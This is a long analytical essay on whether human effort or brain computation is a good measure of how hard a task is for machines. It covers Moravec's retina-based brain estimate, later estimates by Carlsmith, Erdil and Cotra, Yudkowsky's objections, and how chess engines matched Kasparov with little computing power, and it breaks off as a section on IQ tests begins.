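# Is human intelligence the right measure of how hard a task is for machines?

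## What it can mean for a task to be hard

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) most often estimate how hard a task is for a machine by comparison with people. If a task takes a person prolonged effort or years of study, they expect it to be hard for a machine too. A human yardstick rates a task's difficulty for machines by what the task demands of people, such as effort, time, expertise or brain capacity. A task-specific measure rates the task by what the best method for it requires, regardless of what people need.

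Tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and the reverse. People find it hard to multiply two ten-digit numbers and easy to draw a box around each cat in a photograph. For computers it was the other way round. ENIAC, an early American electronic computer, could do 360 multiplications of ten-digit numbers a second, according to APS News' *August 1946* (2002), and by the 1950s this was ordinary work for a computer. Programs that could box cats tolerably well arrived only in the 2010s. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) still described interpreting images as effortless for people and elusive for machines. This common reversal is called Moravec's paradox. But "hard" covers at least five different quantities in this example, and an explanation of one may not explain the others.

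### Five kinds of difficulty

The most familiar measure of how hard a task is is the effort or time it takes people. A magazine article from the 1940s, reprinted in Popular Science (2002), estimated that the average man with pencil and paper needed five minutes to multiply 2,156,789,463 by 1,987,437,846, and might do ten such multiplications in an hour. Kuznetsova and colleagues, who needed millions of boxes drawn around objects in images to train and test programs, measured how long their annotators took to draw one, and the average was 7.4 seconds. Judged by time, the multiplication is about forty times as hard as drawing a box around a cat.

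One measure of difficulty is how much computation a finished method uses each time it does the task. The multiplication method people learn at school takes a hundred products of single digits, plus the additions that combine them, and a modern processor does the whole multiplication in one or two instructions. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes five versions of a program that finds everyday objects, such as cats, and draws boxes around them. For each picture, the smallest version uses 5.4 billion arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOPs) and the largest uses 193.9 billion. By this measure, boxing cats is harder than multiplication by a factor of tens of millions at least. If half of the smallest version's operations are multiplications, ENIAC would have needed almost three months for a single picture. It also could not have stored the picture, because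 its writeable electronic memory held only 200 decimal digits, according to Communications of the ACM.

The five versions also show that the computation needed to perform a task like this depends on how well it is done. The largest version uses 36 times as much computation as the smallest, and its average score on a standard test is 57.5 out of 100, compared with 40.9 for the smallest. A figure for computation is therefore meaningful only with a stated level of performance. This is easy to miss with multiplication, where an answer is either right or wrong.

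Finding cost is the research, data and training computation that people spend to obtain a method. For multiplication, it was close to nothing by the 1940s. ENIAC cost $487,000 to build, but that money paid for a machine to run the arithmetic fast, and its designers already knew how to multiply. For the cats, nobody had a good method. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) note in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that progress on the field's standard test of object detection had been slow between 2010 and 2012. They then applied a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training. On cats, their method scored 69.9 out of 100, compared with 27.0 for one well-known older method and 51.2 for the best of the others they compared.

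That jump depended on a great deal of human labour. Girshick and colleagues first trained their network on about 1.2 million labelled photographs that other researchers had collected, and only then on pictures with boxes. Later collections needed more labelling. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) describes a project to label over 2.5 million objects. The first stage alone, in which workers marked which kinds of object each picture contained, took about 20,000 hours. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) gives the total as more than 70,000 worker hours. The Open Images collection has 15.4 million boxes, and annotators drew about 90% of them by hand. At 7.4 seconds each, that took some 28,000 hours. The machine method was practical partly because the task was easy for people. If each box had taken five minutes, the same collection would have needed more than a million hours.

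Money spent on finding a method can also reduce the computing time a task takes later. The 2013 program cut about 2,000 candidate regions out of each picture and ran its network on each one, which took 53 seconds a picture on an ordinary processor. On an ordinary processor, the smallest version of YOLO26 takes 0.04 seconds a picture and the largest about half a second. Some of the difference is due to faster hardware, but newer programs of this type also predict all the boxes in one pass over the picture instead of processing regions separately. Today's computing time is therefore only an upper limit on what the task requires.

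It is less clear how much of the resources spent developing a system should count toward any one task. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that takes a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines every matching object in a picture. It takes 30 milliseconds on a powerful chip, and it can outline cats as readily as buses. The high-quality part of its training data contains 4 million different phrases and 52 million outlines. We could count all of that data toward the task of outlining cats, or a four-millionth of it, or only the extra data needed to add cats to a model that already handled everything else. These answers differ enormously, and there is no accounting rule for choosing between them. The same problem arises with ENIAC's $487,000, which paid for a machine that could also divide, take square roots and compute the paths of shells.

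A fourth meaning of "hard" is that many existing systems fail at the task. Measuring this requires no theory of the task and no human comparison, only running the systems and counting failures. But the count reflects the systems chosen as well as the task, and for multiplication it depends almost entirely on the systems. A computer running ordinary software for long whole numbers succeeds every time. Most pocket calculators fail, because the full answer has 19 or 20 digits and their displays have room for about 8 to 12. Every YOLO26 detector also fails, because it accepts pictures and returns boxes and has no way to take in a sum. Language models answering without other software would have their own failure rate.

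The last of the five is how much has to be learned. ENIAC learned nothing, because its engineers built the procedure into the wiring. A schoolchild has to learn the products up to nine times nine and a rule for carrying, and can then multiply numbers of any length the same way. With the cats, the machine is the one that has more to learn. Children pick out a cat without being taught where its edges are, while the smallest version of YOLO26 contains 2.4 million numbers that training had to set.

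The multiplication takes a person a long time, but running a program for it takes almost no computation, and finding one takes almost no work. A child needs some years of school to learn it, ENIAC needed no learning, and the task's failure rate is undefined until someone chooses the machines. These five quantities are therefore not rough estimates of a single difficulty. Many infer that a task which takes people a long time will take a machine a lot of computation. That may be true of many tasks, but human time and computation are separate quantities, so the inference needs evidence that they go together.

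### Which human

Measuring difficulty by human performance also requires choosing a human, and the choice can change the result by orders of magnitude. We could choose the average man with a pencil, or Aaryan Shukla, who in December 2024 multiplied ten pairs of eight-digit numbers in his head in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds, or about 15.5 seconds per pair, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)*. Multiplying ten-digit numbers involves about 50% more digit products, so he might need 25 seconds per pair. He told Guinness World Records that he practises two to three hours every day. Anyone with a computer program that keeps every digit of the answer needs only the time to type twenty digits.

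The size of ENIAC's advantage over people depends on who it is compared with and what tools they have. ENIAC could do 108,000 multiplications in the five minutes that the average man spent on one. It was between 5,000 and 10,000 times as fast as Shukla. According to APS News, a skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to work out the path of a shell over 60 seconds of flight, while ENIAC took 30 seconds, which is 2,400 times as fast. This was a longer job than a single multiplication, so the ratios are not strictly comparable.

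Even the time needed to draw a box around a cat, which seems like a task any adult could do, depended on who was drawing and how. Workers on an earlier collection clicked on the corners of an imaginary box, which often lie outside the object, and needed 25.5 seconds per box. The annotators of Open Images had to pass a qualification test of 800 boxes, with limits on both error and time. Kuznetsova and colleagues also gave them a better technique, which was to click on the highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points of the object itself. These annotators took less than a third as long to do the same task.

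When computers matched people at chess depends on which people are meant. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, uses the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest on record. Programs reached beginner level almost as soon as they could play, then took about 49 years to pass the best humans. AI Impacts adds that the human record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, since top players learn from them. A standard based on the best humans can therefore rise as machines improve.

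Which of these reference groups is right depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a machine will save an office worker time should compare it with that worker, tools included, but the comparison should be with an expert if the question is whether the machine has gone beyond what any person can do. Forecasters run into trouble when they use one group to judge how hard a task is and another to judge whether a machine has succeeded at it.

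### Chess and general intelligence

Chess made it pressing to ask whether human intelligence is a good measure of how hard a task is for machines. In 1951 Alan Turing published a program that could play the full game, and, as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* notes, some people had long taken skill at chess for a sign of general intelligence. Three founders of AI research, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They considered whether a device might play excellent chess by means as unlike human thought as a wheel is unlike a leg, but they saw no such device in prospect.

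Two decades later, Douglas Hofstadter turned the same connection into a forecast in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his popular book on minds and formal systems. He expected that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. The programs that could do it would be "programs of general intelligence", and might decline a game because they were bored and would rather discuss poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which had no general intelligence, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

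The computer scientist Ernest Davis had already called the forecast disproved in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written before that win but after an earlier match that Kasparov won. He recalled finding the forecast far-fetched even in 1979. Deep Blue, he wrote, rested on "the narrowest possible principles". It could not answer questions such as what checkmate is, or whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Yet Davis thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had won the earlier match by stepping back from the game, working out the program's weaknesses and exploiting them. Davis held that a reasoner with this power of abstraction has capacities immeasurably beyond one without it. After Kasparov lost in 1997, his play against Deep Blue was no longer a good example of that advantage. The loss did less damage to the claim, which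 concerns what a reasoner can do across many situations, and Davis had said in advance that a stronger chess program would not refute it.

### Two positions

One response to this history is that difficulty is a property of the task and its best method. On this view, champion-level chess is only as hard as the fast search and some knowledge of the game that it turned out to need, even though people also use planning, memory and imagination to play it. This view has several advantages. The computing resources a method uses can be measured, don't depend on which human is chosen for comparison, and stay the same if people get better at the task. The view also explains how a narrow program, one built or trained for a single task or a small family of tasks, can beat every human at that task and be useless for anything else.

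The opposing position is that general ability is the only common measure across tasks. Knowing what chess requires is very little help in working out what translation or plumbing requires, and a list of each task's requirements can't predict how a machine will do on a task that isn't on the list. People can at least try nearly any task. On this view, the interesting questions are how much of that breadth a task requires and whether a general system could do it, meaning a system that can do or learn many unlike tasks without being rebuilt for each. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes how ranking all minds and machines on a single line puts narrow AI below people, even when it outperforms them at particular tasks, because it does so few things.

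This second view needs a scale of general ability, and nobody has a satisfactory one. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concedes that there are many cognitive tasks and many dimensions of ability, and no good overall metric for comparing different organisms. Without such a metric, "needs general intelligence" may just mean "people use a lot of their minds for it", which Newell, Shaw and Simon could have said about chess.

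But the task-specific view also has a gap where forecasters most want help. It gives a figure only once someone has found a good method. Before then, forecasters can at best guess about a method that doesn't exist yet. In 1958 nobody knew how to build a champion chess program, so there was no such figure, and the estimate that people took from human players was wrong.

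## The computing power of the brain as a yardstick

A common scale of general ability needs a unit, and computing power is an obvious candidate. A forecaster could estimate how much computing power it takes to match a human brain, then rate each task by the share of the brain people use for it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known estimate of this kind. He wanted to forecast when machines would match people's general ability, not to rate single tasks. But he also rated people at arithmetic and at chess, and the two ratings differ greatly.

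### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. He started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres lead out of the retina, and each carries a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec counted this as a million detections per image, at about ten images a second. Vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. To match the retina, a computer therefore needs

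1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec took to be 100,000 times that of the retina. He multiplied his figure of 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

The figure of 1,000 MIPS is specific to one task, because it measures the computing power a finished program uses to detect edges and motion. Multiplying it by 100,000 gives an estimate for the whole brain, but that step is sound only if the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per cubic millimetre as the retina does.

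The multiplier is rough. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of such tissue would fit into the brain only 30,000 times. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) had used the same figure for the retina's computing speed but multiplied it by 10,000, which gave an estimate of 10^13 operations per second for the brain.

On Moravec's numbers, scaling by volume also has the odd implication that each of the brain's 100 billion neurons does the work of 1,000 instructions per second, while each of the retina's 100 million neurons does only 10. Anders Sandberg argued in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that volume was the wrong basis because the retina has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Scaling by the number of neurons instead, using Sandberg's counts, gives 1 to 10 million MIPS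 for the brain. He also made an estimate from the connections between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, at least 1,000 times as much.

Moravec replied that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, so volume is a better guide to computing than a count of cells. He agreed that the retina is not typical. It might do more computing for its volume than other tissue because vision matters so much, or less because it has to be transparent. He would have used another part of the brain, but in the 1990s he knew of no convincing program to compare one with.

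### The same brain at arithmetic

Moravec also asked how fast a computer a person could imitate by working through its instructions. His answer was that human general-purpose calculation is worth less than a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. Dividing one rating by the other gives

100,000,000 MIPS ÷ 0.000001 MIPS = 10^14.

The two comparisons give estimates of the same brain's computing power that differ by a factor of at least a hundred trillion (10^14). The average person with pencil and paper takes five minutes to do a ten-digit multiplication that a modern processor does in one or two instructions. By that measure, a person's computing power is a few billionths of a MIPS (million instructions per second), and the estimates differ by a factor of more than 10^16.

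Both ratings are valid. When a person sees an edge, nerve cells wired for that purpose do the work directly, while a computer has to execute many instructions to get the same result. For multiplication, the computer has dedicated circuits, while the person has to recall products learned at school, keep track of the carries and write digits in the right columns. This takes an enormous amount of nerve activity, hardly any of which is arithmetic. A rating in MIPS therefore describes how well a brain suits a particular task compared with how well a computer suits it, rather than a fixed quantity of power that the brain brings to every task.

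Moravec wrote in 1991 that the average computer of the day was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. For the same computers and people, then, the ratio of computer to human ability varied by a factor of 10^12 depending on the task.

If we use the brain's computing power to estimate how many instructions the multiplication takes, five minutes of a whole brain at 10^14 instructions per second comes to 3 × 10^16. Perhaps only a thousandth of the brain is working on the problem, which would lower the estimate to 3 × 10^13. A computer needs only one or two instructions. No reasonable guess about the share of the brain involved would bring the estimate close to that.

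The yardstick is just as awkward for rating machines. Navlab, a vehicle that steered itself on long road trips in the 1990s, used about 100 MIPS, equal to the mental power of a housefly by Moravec's conversion. The equal ratings did not mean that Navlab could find food or dodge a swatter, or that a housefly could keep a car on a road.

### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Moravec thought that the close result between Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov supported his estimate, based on the retina, that the brain has a computing power of 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, though its special chips processed moves only as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. To explain the difference, Moravec supposed that Kasparov, "probably the best human player ever", could apply his brainpower to chess with 1/30 of the efficiency with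 which the retina handles edges. He considered this plausible.

It is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The argument rests on one equation:

power of the matching machine = power of the brain × efficiency at the task.

Moravec knew only the product of the brain's computing power and its efficiency at chess, about 3 million MIPS. A brain of 100 million MIPS with an efficiency of 1/30 fits that figure, but so does a brain of 10 million MIPS at 1/3, or one of 10 billion at 1/3,000. His own rating for arithmetic implies that human efficiency can fall to 10^-14, so the possible values span a very wide range. To test his estimate of the brain's power with the match, he would have needed another way to find out how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess.

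The left side of the equation isn't fixed either. It is the power of the machine that happened to match Kasparov in 1997, and later programs played strong chess on far weaker computers. By this reasoning, Kasparov's efficiency must have fallen as chess programs improved, even though his brain's computing power stayed the same. The figure also depends on which human is chosen. When Moravec rated average computers as about equal to people at chess in 1991, widely available machines ran at roughly 10 MIPS. The machine that matched the world champion six years later was rated at 3 million MIPS.

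### Later estimates of the brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith (2020) compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing power. He used FLOP per second, which is a different unit from instructions per second, but the estimates are so rough that the difference hardly matters.

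Carlsmith calls Moravec's approach the functional method. The researcher picks a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, works out how much computation the machine needs, and scales up to the whole brain. In other examples from Carlsmith's survey, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated 10^14 calculations per second from a model of how the brain locates sounds, and 10^15 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Eric Drexler, who writes on future technology, concluded from programs for image recognition, speech and translation that 10^15 was enough.

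These results lie close together, but they don't independently confirm one another, because everyone started from something the brain does well. If Kurzweil or Drexler had started from long multiplication, the answer would have been tiny. The functional method therefore estimates the brain's computing power on the tasks it does best, and the person making the estimate decides in advance which tasks those are.

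Carlsmith gave the method less weight than the alternatives. He doubted that the retina was typical of the brain. He was unsure what exactly the visual cortex, another common starting point, was doing, and how much computation it would take to copy either one fully. Moravec had argued that his figure covered everything in the retina that mattered, unless the retina produced results no one yet suspected. Some recent neural-network models that predict the activity of retinal cells in detail use much more computation than Moravec allowed, though Carlsmith considered this very weak evidence for a higher figure.

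Carlsmith put more trust in his mechanistic method, which starts from the brain's parts. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. He estimated that a synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 signals per second on average, and that 1 to 100 FLOP would capture the effect of each signal. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. His two other methods use the brain's energy supply and its internal communication. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to do what a brain does, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21.

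Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, made a similar estimate for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. He assumed 100 trillion synapses, each firing between 1 and 100 times a second, with roughly one operation per firing. This gives 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so the brain performs about 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP by age 30. Carlsmith had used lower firing rates, partly because every signal uses energy and the body could not supply enough to sustain the higher rates.

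Estimates based on counting synapses seem to avoid the choice of a task, but they measure how active the brain is, and they come out the same whether a person is recognizing a cat or struggling with arithmetic. Moravec disliked this kind of counting for that reason, writing that "It is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." Carlsmith uses a computer chip to show how misleading such counts can be. Nvidia's V100 has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion clock cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that it performed 2 × 10^19 operations per second. It performs about 10^14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high.

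### Biological anchors

All of these figures except Erdil's lifetime total concern the computation needed to run a mind that already exists. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the computation needed to train such a system, which is part of the computation needed to find one. Her report became known as "biological anchors" because its estimates start from quantities in biology. Carlsmith's work supplied one of the inputs.

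Cotra estimated how large a neural network would have to be to do what a brain does, and how much computation it would take to train one. She projected how quickly computation would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend on it, and how fast better methods would reduce the amount required. The forecast date was when somebody could first afford the training. Since nobody knew how much computation the training would take, she used a weighted average of several guesses, including the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she gave "transformative AI", roughly AI at human level, a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

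The lifetime and evolutionary figures differ enormously, and choosing between them raises the same question as the cat detectors did about how much earlier work should count toward a skill. Erdil argues for counting the lifetime. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes, far too little to specify the strengths of 100 trillion connections, so most of the brain's knowledge must come from learning after conception. In his view, evolution designed the network and its learning method. That is a good reason to keep evolution's contribution separate from lifetime learning, but an engineer who starts without that design has to find a substitute, and the lifetime figure leaves out the work of finding one.

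### Does a machine spend computation as a brain does?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, rejects all forecasts of this kind. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imagined dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Its central objection is that "the resource gets consumed differently". A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that chips and neurons use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky holds that they use computation in equally different ways, and that comparing their computation sounds more sensible only because we know less about how each uses it.

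Yudkowsky notes that a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so whatever a brain does in a moment of perception has to fit into about 100 successive steps. The brain makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once, while a chip can perform billions of steps in succession. A fast machine can imitate many slow ones by doing their jobs in turn, but the reverse isn't generally possible because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Neurons are also noisy, and it takes many of them to do a sum that a few transistors do exactly. Yudkowsky concludes that a skilled enough designer could build a mind as capable as a human one with less computation than the brain uses.

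Yudkowsky argues more generally that the computation a task requires depends on how much the builders understand, and falls as they learn more. Biology supplies a single data point, from evolution, which works without understanding and used very different materials. His imaginary Moravec replies that evolution is a poor engineer, so people with as much computing power as it used should be able to get the same result without too much difficulty. Yudkowsky answers that, if so, the supercomputers of the day should have been better at matching the agility and eyesight of spiders.

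This weakens predictions of dates based on estimates of the brain's computation, but it does much less to weaken the claim that the brain shows how much computation is enough. Carlsmith had already limited himself to that second claim, which he compared to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one across the same river. The count shows that this many bricks will do, but a cleverer design might use far fewer. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* likewise treats the brain's computation as a good upper bound.

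Yudkowsky's 20 watts is a sound bound in this sense too, because the brain proves that some physical device can think on that much power, although no chip designer knows how to make one. Both bounds depend on having the right design. Carlsmith says repeatedly that the software may be very hard to create, and the first program that works could easily need more computation than a brain.

Even if the bound is right, it doesn't help us tell hard tasks from easy ones. If 10^15 FLOP per second is enough for everything a brain can do, it is enough for seeing, chess and multiplication alike. That is far more than multiplication needs, though it might be close to what some other tasks need. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected there to be at least some tasks that use most of the brain and that the brain does almost as efficiently as possible. If we knew which tasks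 these were, the size of the brain would be a good guide to how much computation they require. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea, and we can't check it by looking at how much effort a task takes people.

### How the forecasts have fared

Moravec's forecast about hardware has held up well. In 1998 he expected computers that matched his estimate of the brain's computing power to sell for about $1,000 in the 2020s. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, a V100 delivered about 10^14 FLOP per second for around $10,000. Moravec had earlier forecast about 10 trillion operations per second for $1,000 by the 2030s, which Gwern (2026) calls "remarkably accurate" in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*.

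Moravec also deserves credit for the broader claim that progress in AI follows computing power. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 1998 that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, were unrepresentative. Hanson wrote that many AI researchers avoided those fields because they seemed limited by computing speed, and worked instead on problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. Since then, language models have acquired a great deal of knowledge by training on text, using very large amounts of computation. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the improvement in AI since 2020 to giant data centres.

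Cotra's date has held up worse. Alexander no longer finds a forecast centred on the 2050s plausible, and traces most of the error to her estimate of how quickly methods would improve. She was nearly right about spending and the price of computation, but she assumed that better methods would make each unit of computation about 30% more useful every year, and the real figure was about 200%. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computation, the amount available adjusted for how well people can use it, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. Over five years, that is a difference of more than 200 times. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

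Cotra based the mistaken number mainly on a study of one task. The study found that the computation needed to train a program to recognise images as well as a well-known network from 2012 had halved about every 16 months. She assumed somewhat slower progress for general AI, since researchers can improve faster on a narrow problem with a clear score. Later work found that the rate varies about tenfold between tasks, and that it was faster at the frontier of AI, where there was more left to improve. Her model went wrong because a measurement on one task did not carry over to others. Moravec's would have gone wrong in the same way if he had applied it to arithmetic.

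The brain figures contributed little to the error. Alexander reports that removing every anchor except the most plausible one based on the human brain hardly changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The forecast also spanned about twelve orders of magnitude (a factor of a trillion), and over that range the differences between anchors mattered much less than growth rates that compound every year. So we cannot judge Cotra's estimate of the brain from the forecast's record. Yudkowsky's own predictions have a mixed record. He expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, which now looks right, but he also expected new methods to make her way of measuring progress irrelevant, and Alexander had not seen that happen as of early 2026.

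A more direct test is to compare brains with machines that use about as much computation. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which is at the low end of Erdil's estimate for a person's first 30 years. Erdil judged that by the end of 2024 the leading systems used at least as much computation as a brain, both in training and in use, and far more data. If the brain's computing power were a good measure of difficulty, these systems should have matched people on most tasks at about the same time. Instead, they could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them, which no person can do, while machines still lagged behind people at perception and movement. In 2026 Gwern still described language models as good at writing, programming and reasoning but "physically incompetent". Erdil thinks this unevenness arises because the brain runs many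 different algorithms, some much better than the ones machines use and some worse.

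## How narrow programs beat people with little computation

Machines now have a much better algorithm for chess than people do. Engineers have published how chess programs work, and both programs and people have ratings, so we can trace fairly exactly how a narrow program beats people with so little computation.

### How a chess engine chooses a move

A chess engine, or program that plays chess, looks ahead by listing its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, down to some limit. It scores each final position, roughly by how many pawns' worth of advantage it has. Then it works backwards, giving each earlier position the score of the best position it can reach from there if it is to move, or the worst one for it if the opponent is to move, since the opponent will choose that. Claude Shannon outlined this method, called minimax, in 1949. Feng-hsiung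 Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that chess machines still followed Shannon's basic design.

A chess program can't examine every position far ahead because there are too many. If each move by either player counts as one turn, and a player has b possible moves per turn, looking d turns ahead leads to b^d positions. With 40 moves per turn, a reasonable round number for chess, twelve turns lead to 1.7 × 10^19 positions. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, so it would have needed about 2,700 years to examine them all before making a single move.

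Engines avoid most of this work by alpha-beta pruning, which discards lines that can't affect the choice. Suppose an engine has found a move that leaves it level. It tries another move and finds that the opponent can reply by taking its queen for nothing. It can reject the move without looking at the opponent's other 39 replies, because one good reply is enough to make a move bad. The engine must check all of its own answers to that reply, in case one rescues the move, but for each answer it again needs to find only one good reply by the opponent. Only every second turn multiplies the number of positions by b, so the total is about b^(d/2) instead of b^d. The engine still picks a move as good as the one a full search would find.

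The Chess Programming Wiki gives an exact formula for the best case. When d is even, it comes to 2 × b^(d/2) − 1. With 40 moves per turn, the numbers are:

| Turns ahead | Positions without pruning | Positions with ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 million | 3,199 |
| 8 | 6.6 trillion | 5.1 million |
| 12 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 8.2 billion |

Deep Blue could examine 8.2 billion positions in 41 seconds. In the roughly three minutes it had for each move, it examined nearly 40 billion. That let it look about twelve turns ahead on ordinary lines, and up to about 40 on lines where one side kept forcing the other's reply.

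An engine gets the full saving only if it tries the best move first in every position, and it saves nothing if it always tries the worst first. It can't know the best move before searching, but quick guesses such as trying captures first work well. *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* describes the order that real chess programs achieve as almost perfect.

Engines also search further where the score is likely to be misleading. If a search stops just after a queen takes a pawn, the score won't reflect that the opponent can take the queen next. Engines follow captures past the usual limit until one side runs out of them or prefers to stop. According to Hsu, this makes them examine two to four times as many positions. In an early measurement, a program that followed captures this way played as well as one that didn't but searched four turns further. Searching four more turns usually means examining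 up to a thousand times as many positions.

### Kasparov's level on a 1994 processor

Deep Blue's computing power was still enormous. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what Deep Blue's chips did for one position. By that estimate, the machine's computing power was equivalent to about 8 million MIPS, more than twice Moravec's figure for it. Later programs needed a tiny fraction of that.

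*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a LessWrong post by hippke, tested how well a modern chess engine would play on old computers. To simulate a slower processor, hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8, one of the strongest engines without a neural network, could examine during a game, which has much the same effect. The slowed versions played 10,000 matches against other versions and older engines. Using old benchmark results, hippke converted each limit into a processor speed in MIPS, and that speed into the year when computers that fast became available.

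On modern hardware, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. At the speed of a good desktop computer from 1997, it still had about 3,000, or 150 points more than Kasparov, whose level hippke put at 2,850. It fell to his level at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 processor, which Intel introduced in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. If these figures are right, a desktop computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did, had anyone known how to write the program.

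However, no 486 played any of these games. The conversions to MIPS might be off by 20%, hippke estimated, and were certainly off by less than 50%. The slowed versions also kept the same amount of memory, which may be unrealistic for very old machines but probably matters little. Stockfish normally uses 128 megabytes, which a 486 could have had, though few did. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke put the effect of memory size at only a few rating points.

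The ratings are a bigger source of doubt about the exact speed at which Stockfish and Kasparov were equal. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) warns that an Elo rating of 1800 among engines isn't the same as 1800 among people, because each group's ratings come only from its own games. Kasparov earned his rating against people, while Stockfish's came from games between engines.

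In 2021 hippke repeated the measurement in more detail in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. This time Stockfish 8 started with a rating of 3302 at 17.5 million positions per move, and hippke repeatedly halved the number of positions. The first three halvings lowered the rating by only 14, 20 and 28 points. The last three, from 34,000 positions to 4,300, lowered it by 277, 201 and 335. Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating at somewhere between 68,000 positions per move, where it was rated 2802, and 137,000, where it was rated 2977, while Deep Blue had examined several hundred thousand times as many.

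Stockfish may have been stronger at low speeds than these numbers suggest, because games between versions of one program exaggerate differences in strength. Two versions were 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's tests but only 379 apart in a list that included many other engines.

The second experiment put the date at which a home computer could have matched Kasparov at 1997 instead of 1994. The engines that people actually had on their home computers reached his level in about 2006. Even the 1997 date may be too late. By the benchmarks that hippke collected, Stockfish 8 examines 6,200 positions a second on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995. That is 1.1 million positions in three minutes, enough for a rating of about 3,200 on hippke's scale. The exact year is uncertain, but this doesn't affect the main result that Kasparov's level took very little computing power.

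We can now repeat Moravec's argument about Deep Blue with the 486 in its place. He put the brain at 100 million MIPS, so

100,000,000 MIPS ÷ 70 MIPS ≈ 1.4 million.

By Moravec's reasoning, Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. If a 486 could match him, the efficiency would be 1 in 1.4 million. Keeping the efficiency at 1/30 would put the whole brain at 2,100 MIPS, about as much as Moravec allowed for two retinas. Even if playing at Kasparov's level took ten times as much computing power as hippke found, the brain would still have more than 100,000 times as much power as the matching machine.

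We can therefore learn almost nothing from chess about how powerful the brain is. 70 MIPS is also not the minimum needed to match Kasparov. Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8 on modern hardware, although hippke strongly suspected that little was left to gain on a machine as slow as a 486.

### A short program that passes IQ tests

IQ tests are harder to dismiss as a special case than chess, because psychologists designed them to measure ability across many kinds of problems. If a small program could do well on one, the test might not measure that ability in machines, even though it does in people.

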